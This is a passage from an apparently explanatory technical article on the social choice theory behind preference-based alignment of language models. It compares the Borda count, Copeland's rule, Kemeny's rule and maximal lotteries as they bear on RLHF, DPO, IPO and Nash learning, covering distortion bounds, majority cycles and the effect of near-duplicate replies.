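| B beats C | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Borda score of A | 0.76 | 0.50 |
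| Borda score of B | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Borda score of C | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The Borda winner is now correct in both versions: A in version 1 and B in version 2. This improvement depends on everyone having the same γ. If the two raters who favour B answered carelessly, they would appear to care less than they do.

Some distortion remains because win probabilities saturate, so strong preferences count for less per unit of utility than weak ones. A slight preference shifts a person's choice probability by γ/4 per unit of utility. A preference of the maximum strength, 1, shifts it by only σ(γ) − ½. The ratio of these two rates is

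D = (γ/4) / ( σ(γ) − ½ ) = (γ/2) × (1 + e^−γ) / (1 − e^−γ)

For γ = 4.6, the rates are 1.15 and 0.49, and D is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below D when developers collect one comparison from each person and there are many possible replies.

The proof uses a population much like the students in the college example. In it, 2.3% of people value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the rest value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. With γ at 4.6, the small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel out. Every reply then beats every other half the time, so no method can find the special reply from the comparisons except by luck. Yet the special reply has an average utility of 0.0229, which is 2.34 times the others' average of 0.0098.

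Collecting several comparisons from each person could help if the method used the fact that the same people would keep choosing the special reply. The limit still holds for any method, including the Borda count, that gives little probability to a reply that loses to every other reply by a majority.

*Nash learning*, which trains a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof is short. If U is average utility, then for any two policies p and q,

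win rate of p against q − ½ ≤ (γ/4) × U(p) − ( σ(γ) − ½ ) × U(q)

Let p be the Nash policy and q the policy with the highest average utility. Since p wins at least half the time against q, the left side of the inequality is at least zero, and U(q) can be at most D times U(p). The Borda count compares two replies only by how each does against other replies, so its proof uses such inequalities twice and gives a limit of D² instead of D.

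| Chance of picking the worst reply over the best | γ | Nash learning (D) | Upper limit for the Borda count (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 12% | 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.005% | 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These figures apply when there is no limit on how far a policy can move from the reference policy. In that case, RLHF always chooses the Borda winner. The Borda count's true worst-case distortion may be lower than the figures in the last column. For large γ, Gölz and colleagues place it between about γ, which is twice the best possible distortion, and γ²/4.

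A high distortion doesn't always mean a large loss. In the example with the special reply, the loss from choosing another reply is 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where the scale has its zero, which we can't learn from comparisons. If we extended the scale and made every reply worth 0.5 more to everyone, the comparisons and the loss would stay the same, but the ratio would fall to 1.03.

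### The effect of staying close to the reference policy

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a policy, so the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit. Gölz and colleagues have the following results for large γ.

| Method | No limit on leaving the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about γ/2 | about γ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about γ and γ²/4 | can grow exponentially with γ |

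The limit hurts RLHF because it can rule out the Borda winner and force a choice between replies that the reward model has ranked badly. We can reconstruct the problem with three replies, X, Y and Z, and γ set to 4.6. Of the raters, 95% value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0. The other 5% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The average utilities are 0.95 for Z, 0.21 for X and 0.05 for Y.

Now suppose Z appears in the comparisons 60 times as often as X or Y. The rewards for X and Y then depend almost entirely on how they do against Z. X beats Z 5.1% of the time and Y beats it 5.9% of the time, because 5% of people love Y, so Y gets the higher reward. Without a limit, the policy would choose Z, and the ranking of X and Y wouldn't matter. But if the reference policy almost never produces Z, training can only shift probability between X and Y, and it shifts nearly all of it to Y. The resulting policy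 has about a quarter of the average utility X would give.

With γ at 10 and X worth 0.1 to the majority, one person in 5,000 who loves Y is enough to produce the same error, even though X is then 500 times as good as Y on average. However, Z has to appear more than 20,000 times as often as the other two, so an error this large requires comparisons very different from the replies the policy will produce.

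Oko, Ulichney and colleagues confirm in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They analyse a form of RLHF that clips rewards to a limited range. In a representative case, its distortion is proportional to γ × B, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's frequency in the comparisons to its frequency under the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion is at most proportional to γ, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

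*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that RLHF without a mismatch can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. This is more optimistic than the bound, since at γ = 4.6 even the best method may obtain less than half the available utility in the worst case. The result still gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons between the reference policy's replies instead of reusing comparisons between other models' replies.

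If developers choose the two replies in a pair together rather than independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any γ. Gölz and colleagues think this matters for Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The top model could in theory be far less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, though they don't estimate how often this happens.

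### Different replies for different people

Much of the conflict disappears if the chatbot can give people different replies. Giving A to the three raters and B to the other two yields an average utility of 6.4 in version 1 and 1 in version 2, higher than any single reply achieves in either version. This doesn't require knowing how strongly people prefer one reply to another, because everyone within each group has the same favourite. A college chatbot that knew students' family incomes could likewise mention the Pell Grant only to those who might qualify.

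Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, turn this idea into a training method. The developer lists groups in advance, using what the system knows about its users, and the groups may overlap. Overlaps make the problem difficult because a user in several groups still receives only one reply. The method keeps a policy for each group, combines the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after each comparison. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would divide the data too finely, since 10 groups can produce more than 1,000 combinations.

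With enough comparisons, the distortion within every group is at most D, relative to the best single policy for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite reply, and the limit on training permits that reply, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to a group's size. A group that makes up 1% of users needs ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

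Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same policy. That group got about 93% of the utility of its best single policy, compared with about 78% under Nash learning. The method also reduced distortion for every group evaluated, both in the coffee test and in another where a language model had rated six answers to a question. Choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among all possible replies to a prompt, and people's tastes in coffee don't affect anyone else.

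Personalisation can't settle disagreements about decisions that affect several people, such as who should receive a donated kidney. For these cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's preferences separately and then combine them. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, such as a patient's age. A model's *impact* is a list with one number for each feature. Each number measures how much the model's choices favour that feature compared with choosing at random. A person's gain or loss is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

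Average utility is then a linear function of the impact. A developer can search for the impact with the highest average, limit how much any person or group may lose, and work back to the model that produces it. In version 1 of the five-rater example, a developer might require that nobody's expected utility fall below 0.25. The best policy would then choose A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, lowering the average from 6 to 4.75 to protect the two raters who get nothing from A. To calculate this reduction, the developer has to know the utilities and be able to compare them between people.

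## How the winner depends on what it is compared with

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so changing the opponents can change the winner even if nobody's preferences change. For example, if three of five raters rank the replies A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. Although nobody ranks C first, removing it makes A the winner, because three of the five raters prefer A to B.

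### How often C has to appear

Instead of removing C, we can make it a rarer or more common opponent. Suppose the opponents are A, B and C with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, and a comparison of a reply with itself counts as half a win. Then

score of A = 0.5 p_A + 0.6 p_B + 0.6 p_C

score of B = 0.4 p_A + 0.5 p_B + 1.0 p_C

Subtracting the first line from the second, and using the fact that the three probabilities add up to 1, gives

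B's lead over A = 0.4 p_C − 0.1 (p_A + p_B) = 0.5 p_C − 0.1

B therefore wins exactly when C makes up more than 20% of the opponents. B does 40 percentage points better than A against C and 10 points worse against either A or B, so one comparison with C offsets four with A or B. The split between A and B among the remaining opponents doesn't matter. With uniform opponents, C appears a third of the time and B leads by about 7 points. If C appears 10% of the time, A leads by 5 points.

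Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give a condition under which the choice of opponents can't affect the order. Preferences are *strongly transitive* if the replies can be ranked so that each one beats or ties with those below it and, for any three replies, the top one beats the bottom one at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the bottom one. A higher-ranked reply then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average can't be lower. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models always produce such preferences. The five raters' preferences aren't strongly transitive, because A beats B but beats C only 60% of the time, while B beats C every time.

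When the condition fails, the effect can be large. For any number of replies above two, Chen and colleagues construct preferences for which the reply that beats all the others by a majority can take any place except last, depending on what it is compared with.

### Near-copies

The replies being compared can also change because the list contains several versions of the same reply. Suppose the model produces reply C more than once with slightly different wording, and every rater ranks the versions next to each other. The table shows each reply's score against the other replies only.

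| Replies on the list | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A, B and two versions of C | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A, B and ten versions of C | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Voting theorists call such near-copies *clones*. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), following Tideman (1987), defines a set of candidates as clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing clones never changes the result, except perhaps which clone wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) says the Borda count violates this condition badly.

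Copies can even help the candidate they resemble. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), candidate a beats candidate b by 62 points to 38. Adding a second version of b, which every voter ranks just below the original, makes b win by 138 points to 124, because the 38 voters who prefer b now place b two positions above a instead of one. If at least one voter prefers b, adding enough inferior copies will make b win.

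Copies that raters can't tell apart have a different effect and can make the copied response lose. If the model produces A, C and four interchangeable versions of B, each version of B wins only half its comparisons with the others. C is now one opponent in six, below the 20% threshold, so A wins.

Near-copies are normal in generated text. Halpern and colleagues point out that the replies a developer compares are only a sample of the possible ones, and that the number of versions of each answer reflects how the developer sampled and filtered them as much as what people prefer. They discuss weighting the comparisons to correct for this. If the ten versions of C share the weight of a single opponent, B's score returns to about what it was with one version. This requires someone to decide which replies count as the same answer.

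### Optimising against a chosen opponent

Since the opponents matter, we can make them an explicit part of the Borda function. Let μ be any policy. The *generalised Borda score* of a reply is

score of a against μ = average of f(x, a, b) over replies b drawn from μ

With a uniform μ, this is the ordinary Borda function. AE-Borda-DPO uses the reference policy as μ.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this score, called *identity preference optimization* (IPO). It looks for the policy π that maximises

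average score of π's replies against μ − β × KL(π, π_ref)

This is the objective of RLHF with the generalised Borda score in place of the reward, so its solution contains e^(score/β) where RLHF's contains e^(r/β). IPO reaches this solution without calculating any scores, by minimising a loss on recorded comparisons:

loss = ( log( π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) − log( π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

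where w and l are the winning and losing replies, both drawn from μ. Every comparison pulls the two log-ratios towards the same fixed gap, 1/(2β), in favour of the winner. If one reply beats another in 60% of their comparisons, 60% of the pulls go one way and 40% the other, so on average they favour a gap of 0.1/β. With only two replies, equally common under μ, that is exactly the difference between their scores divided by β.

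Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted to correct a weakness in DPO. If 80% of raters prefer one reply to another, three labels will all favour the preferred reply about half the time. When they do, the DPO loss for this pair keeps falling as the losing reply's probability approaches zero, however large β is, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy stops working. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so IPO can't change the reference policy's odds between two replies by more than a factor of e^(1/β).

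IPO also follows the Borda count more closely than DPO does. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) shows that with uniform opponents and complete rankings, the logarithm of a reply's probability ratio under IPO rises in direct proportion to its Borda points, while DPO preserves only the order of the points.

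Because IPO responds to the size of each score, the choice of μ matters even when it can't change the order. In the deposit example, the detailed reply has a reward of 3, the vague one 1, and the one that only recommends a lawyer 0. With a β of 0.1, if every opponent only recommends a lawyer, the detailed reply wins 95% of the time and the vague one 73%, and IPO multiplies the odds of the detailed reply over the vague one by 9. If every opponent is as good as the detailed reply, they win 50% and 12% of the time, and IPO multiplies those odds by 45. Chen and colleagues prove that in many cases where a few good replies compete with a long tail of bad ones, drawing opponents more often from the top replies makes the trained policy more concentrated.

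### Redrawing the opponents as the policy improves

Developers often collect new comparisons from the model they have just trained, which makes the policy its own opponent. The table shows the results of IPO on the five raters' preferences when β is 0.1, the reference policy stays uniform, and each round's opponents come from the previous round's policy.

| Round | C's share of the opponents | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
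|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Eventually | 5% | 64% | 31% | 5% |

B wins the first round because it beats C so reliably. But training nearly eliminates C, which removes nearly all of B's advantage, so A overtakes B in the second round and stays ahead.

Nash learning would find the policy in the last row. Holliday and colleagues show that its solution satisfies the same equation as IPO's, with the policy itself as μ. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) also reports that online IPO is equivalent to an algorithm for Nash learning. So a developer can start with a Borda count and end with a different voting rule just by refreshing the data.

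Chen and colleagues prove that the process can oscillate forever when majorities form a cycle. They also give a condition that guarantees it will settle. For the five raters and a fixed reference policy, the condition requires a β above about 0.26. This is stricter than necessary, since the process in the table settles with a β of 0.1.

If the developer also replaces the reference policy with the latest model in every round, small advantages add up, and for the five raters A's probability approaches 100%. Chen and colleagues prove that strongly transitive preferences lead to the same kind of collapse onto a single reply, apart from exact ties. They also calculated the updates for 118 sets of cyclic preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, constructed from ratings in an NVIDIA dataset with four replies to each prompt. Larger updates and more reliance on the latest model produced more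 oscillation in the cyclic cases and more collapse in the transitive ones. A language model that generalises between replies may behave differently from these four-option calculations, but the results support keeping a fixed reference policy and drawing some of the opponents from a fixed source.

### Arrow's condition

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition that rules out any influence of C on the order of A and B. Under the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, society's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow's famous *impossibility theorem* states that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking satisfies this condition together with three others:

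- The method works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- There is no dictator, whose preferences always decide society's.

The Borda count meets these three conditions and violates independence. Suppose the two raters who rank the replies B, C, A move C to the bottom, so their ranking becomes B, A, C. None of the five raters has changed the order of A and B, but A now beats B by 8 points to 7. The result is the same as if C had been removed, because a reply that everyone ranks last adds the same number of points to each of the others.

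The usual argument for independence is that it prevents vote splitting. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, illustrates this with three Republican candidates from 2016. Suppose 40% of voters rank them Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If only first places count, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. Had Rubio's supporters put Rubio last, Kasich would have won with 60%, a reversal that independence forbids.

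### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it also excludes evidence about how strongly people feel. If someone ranks z between x and y, the difference in how much they like x and y is probably larger than if they ranked z above or below both.

The argument needs one premise, that the utilities are *exchangeable*, meaning that before we see the ranking, we have no reason to expect any option to differ from the others in how good it is or how it relates to them. Suppose a person's three utilities are r, t and s, from highest to lowest. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y is r − s. If z is at the top, the gap is t − s, and if z is at the bottom, it is r − t. These last two cases are equally likely, and their gaps add up to r − s. The gap between x and y is therefore twice as large on average when z lies between them, as it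 is in the Borda count.

For the five raters, each of the two preferences for B over A counts twice because C lies between B and A on those ballots, so B wins by 4 to 3. A wider gap in rank indicates a stronger preference only on average. In version 1 of the raters' utilities, the two who rank C in the middle care far less about the choice between A and B than the three who put A first.

Maskin therefore replaces Arrow's condition with a weaker one, *modified independence*. Society's ranking of x and y may depend on how each person ranks them and on how many options each person places between them, but on nothing else. This still prevents the vote splitting in the Republican example, because Rubio's supporters never place Rubio between Kasich and Trump. But C can still affect which of A and B ranks higher.

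Maskin's theorem states that the Borda count is the only method of ranking options that satisfies modified independence and six other premises:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works for every possible set of rankings.
- *Anonymity*: it treats all voters equally.
- *Neutrality*: it treats all options equally.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x doesn't fall relative to y in the result, and a tie between them turns into a win for x.
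- *Ranking consistency*: if several separate groups of voters each arrive at the same ranking, without ties, the option at the top of it also comes first when the groups vote together.
- *Continuity*: a gradual change in the ballots can't reverse two options without passing through a tie.

The theorem also assumes infinitely many voters, none of whom is indifferent between two options.

One part of the proof applies directly to the five raters. Suppose a third of voters rank the replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings in the same proportions. If the method put A above B, neutrality and anonymity would require it to also put B above C and C above A, which no ranking can do, so A and B must tie.

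In this electorate, two-thirds of voters place A one position above B, and one-third place B two positions above A. Under modified independence, the order of A and B depends only on these proportions, so A and B must tie whenever the proportions are the same. Positive responsiveness then implies that A needs more than two-thirds to win. Only 60% of the five raters place A above B, so B comes first. This argument doesn't use ranking consistency or continuity, so anyone who thinks A should win has to reject one of the remaining premises. The obvious candidate is modified independence, under which the position of C counts as evidence regardless of whether that evidence is good.

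### Gendler's other rules

Modified independence doesn't single out the Borda count without ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed other rules for three candidates that satisfy modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and unrestricted domain. They also respect unanimous preferences. Maskin gives one of Gendler's rules explicitly. Let b₁ and b₂ be the shares of voters who place x one and two positions above y, and let b₋₁ and b₋₂ be the shares who place y one and two positions above x. The rule puts x above y if

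(6 + b₂ + b₋₁) × (2b₂ − b₋₁) + (6 + b₁ + b₋₂) × (b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0

Without the two factors that start with 6, this would be the Borda count. The factors vary between 6 and 7, so this rule can reverse the Borda count's result only when it is close. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 27 place x two positions above y, 10 place x one position above y, and 63 place y one position above x. The Borda count favours x by 64 to 63, but Gendler's rule favours y.

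Maskin excludes such rules with ranking consistency, so the defence of the Borda count depends on this premise as well as on the argument about strength of preference. Almost every voting method in use satisfies ranking consistency, and it is a natural requirement for training data. If raters from two contractors separately produce the same ranking, pooling their comparisons shouldn't put a different reply first. The dispute doesn't change the result for the five raters, because all their ballots come from the cycle of three rankings in Maskin's proof, and Gendler's rules agree with the Borda count whenever that is the case.

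### From candidates to generated replies

Maskin was thinking of elections and policy choices, where the options are few and distinct. Some decisions about chatbots are similar, such as choosing between three written policies on medical advice. In most preference data, however, the options are whatever replies a model happened to generate.

At first, exchangeability still seems to hold after this change. Maskin justifies it by supposing that society chooses its voting rule before knowing the options. Replies that a developer draws independently from one model fit that description well, because until somebody reads them, there is no reason to expect one to be better than another.

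But the developer can read the replies. If C and C′ differ by one word, their utilities are almost certainly close for every rater, so a rater who places both of them between B and A has provided hardly more evidence of a strong preference than one who places only C there. Modified independence takes into account only the number of replies in between, not their content. With ten versions of C on the list, the two raters who rank B first each place B eleven positions above A, and together they would outvote 21 raters who rank A first and B second. Somebody who knows nothing about the options can infer strength only as Maskin does, but developers know a great deal about theirs.

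Neutrality, the equal treatment of candidates, causes a related problem. It is fair when each candidate is a separate option, but when the candidates are wordings, it gives more weight to answers that the model phrases in many ways. Maskin accepts that neutrality isn't always appropriate, for example when a vote gives special status to keeping things as they are.

Even without near-copies, the number of replies between B and A in a large sample depends on how often the model produces replies that a rater would place there. A newer model that rarely produces replies like C would make the same rater's unchanged preference for B look weaker. The premise that options in the middle indicate the strength of a preference therefore holds only relative to one source of replies, and developers change that source whenever they update the model.

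Developers could avoid this by fixing a list of distinct opponents in advance, as an election does, and keeping it when the model changes. Scores would then be comparable across models, and near-copies would have no effect. The choice of list would still matter, since leaving out C makes A the winner. A fixed list also becomes less useful as models improve, because scores can barely rise once a model beats nearly every reply on it.

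## Borda against majority-based rules, and the incentive to misreport

Many voting theorists would reject the Borda count's result for the five raters. Three of the five prefer reply A to reply B, and three prefer A to C, yet B wins. These theorists hold that a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option by majority, should always come first. The main argument for this standard is stability. If a chatbot gives reply B, three of the five raters would vote to replace it with A, and no later vote would replace A with anything else. Defenders of the Borda count, such as Maskin, object that the majority standard ignores evidence of how strongly people feel.

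### How far the two standards can disagree

The Borda count can't contradict majorities completely, because it never ranks a Condorcet winner last or an option that loses to every other by majority first. A Condorcet winner beats each rival more than half the time, so its Borda score is above one half. Borda scores average exactly one half, so some other option must score below one half and rank lower. By the same reasoning, an option that loses to every other by majority scores below one half, so some other option must score above one half and rank higher.

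Both results also hold when some opponents are more common than others, if comparing an option with itself counts as half a win. The scores, weighted by how often each option appears as an opponent, still average one half. This is why Chen and colleagues could move a Condorcet winner to any place except last by changing its opponents.

The first guarantee is weak. Suppose that 501 of 1,000 raters rank a reply first and the other 499 rank it last. The reply is a Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.501, but it can still come 99th out of 100 replies. This happens if all the raters agree on which of the other replies is worst and split evenly on the remaining 98, which then score about 0.505 each.

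The second guarantee rules out the fault Borda found in ordinary elections. In his example of 21 voters, the candidate with the most first-place votes loses to each of the others by 13 votes to 8 and has a Borda score of only 0.38.

### Majority cycles

Sometimes no option meets the majority standard. Suppose two of the three raters who favour A change their ranking to C > A > B. One rater now ranks the replies A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 1. Whichever reply the chatbot gives, a majority would prefer a different one, although each rater's ranking is consistent.

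Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when the majorities form no cycle. The original five raters' majorities form no cycle, so rewards in the order A, B, C would agree with all of them, but Bradley–Terry training still puts B first. A cycle makes the required rewards contradictory. If each majority in a three-reply cycle is two-thirds, as in an example from Dong and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry formula requires a reward gap of 0.69 at each step. The three gaps add up to 2.08, but they should add up to zero because the steps lead back to the first reply.

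With three replies, Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle. For n replies, they prove that

probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂ × n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so cycles become nearly certain as the number of replies grows. The theorem assumes at least three raters, each with a complete ranking that doesn't depend on anyone else's. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the *Luce model*. In this model, each reply has a weight, and a rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining replies, and so on. The weights have to stay within fixed limits however many replies there are.

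Dong and colleagues describe this result as one about growing numbers of raters, but in the theorem the number of replies grows. In the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers one reply to another is the first reply's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's majority preferences contain no cycles. Cycles appear because a small panel's rankings contain chance disagreements, and among hundreds of replies some of these will form a cycle. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a reward function can't describe the preferences of a large public.

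A cycle among poor replies also does no harm if one good reply beats them all. Liu and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner becomes rare too, but much more slowly. With m raters, its probability is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of raters, rounded up. For three raters this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many replies make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. Both results treat every new reply as a fresh opportunity for raters to disagree. Many of a chatbot's replies are rewordings of a few answers, and raters who like one version will usually like the next.

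### Maximal lotteries

When no single reply beats all the others, a developer can choose a mixture of replies. A *maximal lottery* gives each reply a probability such that a reply drawn from it wins at least half the time against any other reply or mixture. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing the idea and Fishburn with developing it.

A maximal lottery is a best strategy for a game in which two players each pick a reply, and the player whose reply a random rater prefers wins. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists. Both players have the same choices, so neither has an advantage if both play as well as possible. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

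For a cycle of three replies, the solution is simple. Call the winner's share of the raters minus the loser's share the *margin*. Each reply's probability is then proportional to the margin in the contest that it takes no part in. In the cycle above, the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. The lottery therefore picks A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. Against an opponent who always plays A, it wins

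0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.5

and it also wins exactly half the time against B and against C. The Borda scores are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the Borda count picks C because of its large victory over A. The lottery favours B because only A beats B, and an opponent who plays A risks a heavy defeat by C.

Liu and colleagues see such mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it happens only when there is no Condorcet winner. For the original five raters, the lottery always picks A, which two of them rank last. The lottery can also change abruptly. If 51% of raters rank the replies A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, the lottery always picks A. If the first group shrinks to 49%, it always picks B. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) illustrates this sensitivity with users who speak different languages, and proposes choosing the mixture with the best worst-case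 result over a range of possible populations.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues turned this game into a training method, *Nash learning from human feedback*. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that its solution is a maximal lottery when there is no penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

Developers first train a *preference model*, a network that takes a prompt and two replies and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. With enough data, its predictions don't depend on how often each reply appears in the comparisons. For the five raters, it would predict that A beats B 60% of the time whether C was common or rare, whereas the Borda winner depends on how common C is.

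The policy then learns by competing against a version of itself. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Mix the current policy π with the reference policy:

   mix(a) ∝ π(a)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(a)^(ηβ)

2. Raise the probability of replies that do well against this mixture:

   new π(a) ∝ mix(a) × e^(η × win rate of a against the mixture)

The sign ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, η is the step size, and β is the strength of the penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

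For the five raters, the process ends at the same mixture that IPO reaches when developers keep redrawing its opponents. With a β of 0.1, the penalty leaves B with a 31% share even though A is the Condorcet winner. The penalty also guarantees a single solution, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a *quantal response equilibrium*, an idea from economics in which players are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

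Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitably shrinking step sizes, the KL divergence between this solution and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With a β of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes exact updates to a list of probabilities, and a language model can only approximate those updates.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested several versions of Nash-MD on summarising text, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version beat a model trained by RLHF in 60% of comparisons. Five other versions, which gave the reference policy more weight in the opponent, won between 28% and 56%. A further version, trained only against the starting model, won 15%. Its objective was in effect a Borda score with the starting model as the opponent, but its training probably fell short, so the result is weak evidence against Borda. It beat the starting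 model, which was its goal, in 94% of comparisons, while the other trained models did so in 96–99%.

Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either RLHF or Nash learning is superior, because the two methods relied on different learned models. The experiment also used a single AI judge, so it can't show what happens when raters disagree.

### Losses that implement other voting rules

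Developers can follow majority preferences without training a preference model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting rewards. The fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority vote. For the five raters, this rule puts A first. This approach requires several labels for every pair.

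An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, change the loss instead. One of their losses imitates *Kemeny's rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. The five raters make 15 choices between them. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 4 of these and B, A, C contradicts 5, so A comes first. With w and l as the winning and losing replies, the loss is

Kemeny loss = σ( −( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ) / τ )

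When τ is small, each comparison's term is close to 0 if the winner has the higher reward and close to 1 if it doesn't, so the total is roughly the number of choices the rewards contradict. The ordinary comparison loss keeps rising as a mistake gets larger, so the rewards that minimize it will contradict a narrow majority when that avoids larger errors elsewhere.

Their other loss is meant to imitate Copeland's rule:

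Copeland loss = −s( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ) + (λ/2) × ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )²

Here s is an S-shaped function that rises from near −1 to near 1, and λ sets a penalty that stops the rewards from growing without limit.

An and colleagues tested both losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate reward for each option, and did not train a language model. When the preferences came from groups with different utilities, ordinary training often missed the Condorcet winner. The Kemeny loss always found it, and the Copeland loss found it when the majorities were stable.

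The name "Copeland loss" is misleading. The theorems about it cover only a single pair or rewards that are already fixed, not the ranking that training produces. If the penalty weight λ is small and the gaps in reward are large, s is nearly −1 or 1 for every pair, and the total loss counts contradicted choices, as Kemeny's rule does. If λ is large, the gaps stay so small that s is almost linear in them. Each fitted reward is then proportional to the reply's wins minus its losses, which gives the Borda order. For the five raters, a small λ puts A first and a large λ puts B first.

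An and colleagues suggest that stopping training early can serve as the penalty, so a developer who stops too soon could end up with a Borda count by accident. The Kemeny loss carries a similar risk because, if all rewards start out equal, training first raises B the most, and A overtakes it only later. Both losses are also nearly flat for large mistakes, so training corrects them slowly.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training with Bradley–Terry or a similar convex loss can miss the majority's ranking even when the reward can be any polynomial up to some fixed degree. Their example needs only three voters, and a linear reward function could express the majority's ranking, so the failure comes from the loss rather than from a lack of flexibility in the reward model. The theorem doesn't apply to the Kemeny loss, which isn't convex.

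### Copies, cost and average utility

The table compares the three rules for a list of n options.

| | Borda count | Copeland's rule | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five raters | B | A | A |
| Five raters with a cycle | C | Three-way tie | 20% A, 60% B, 20% C |
| Always picks a Condorcet winner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of exact copies | Can change the winner | Can change the winner if there is a cycle | Copies share their original's probability |
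| What developers have to estimate | n average win rates | n(n − 1)/2 majority verdicts | n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities |

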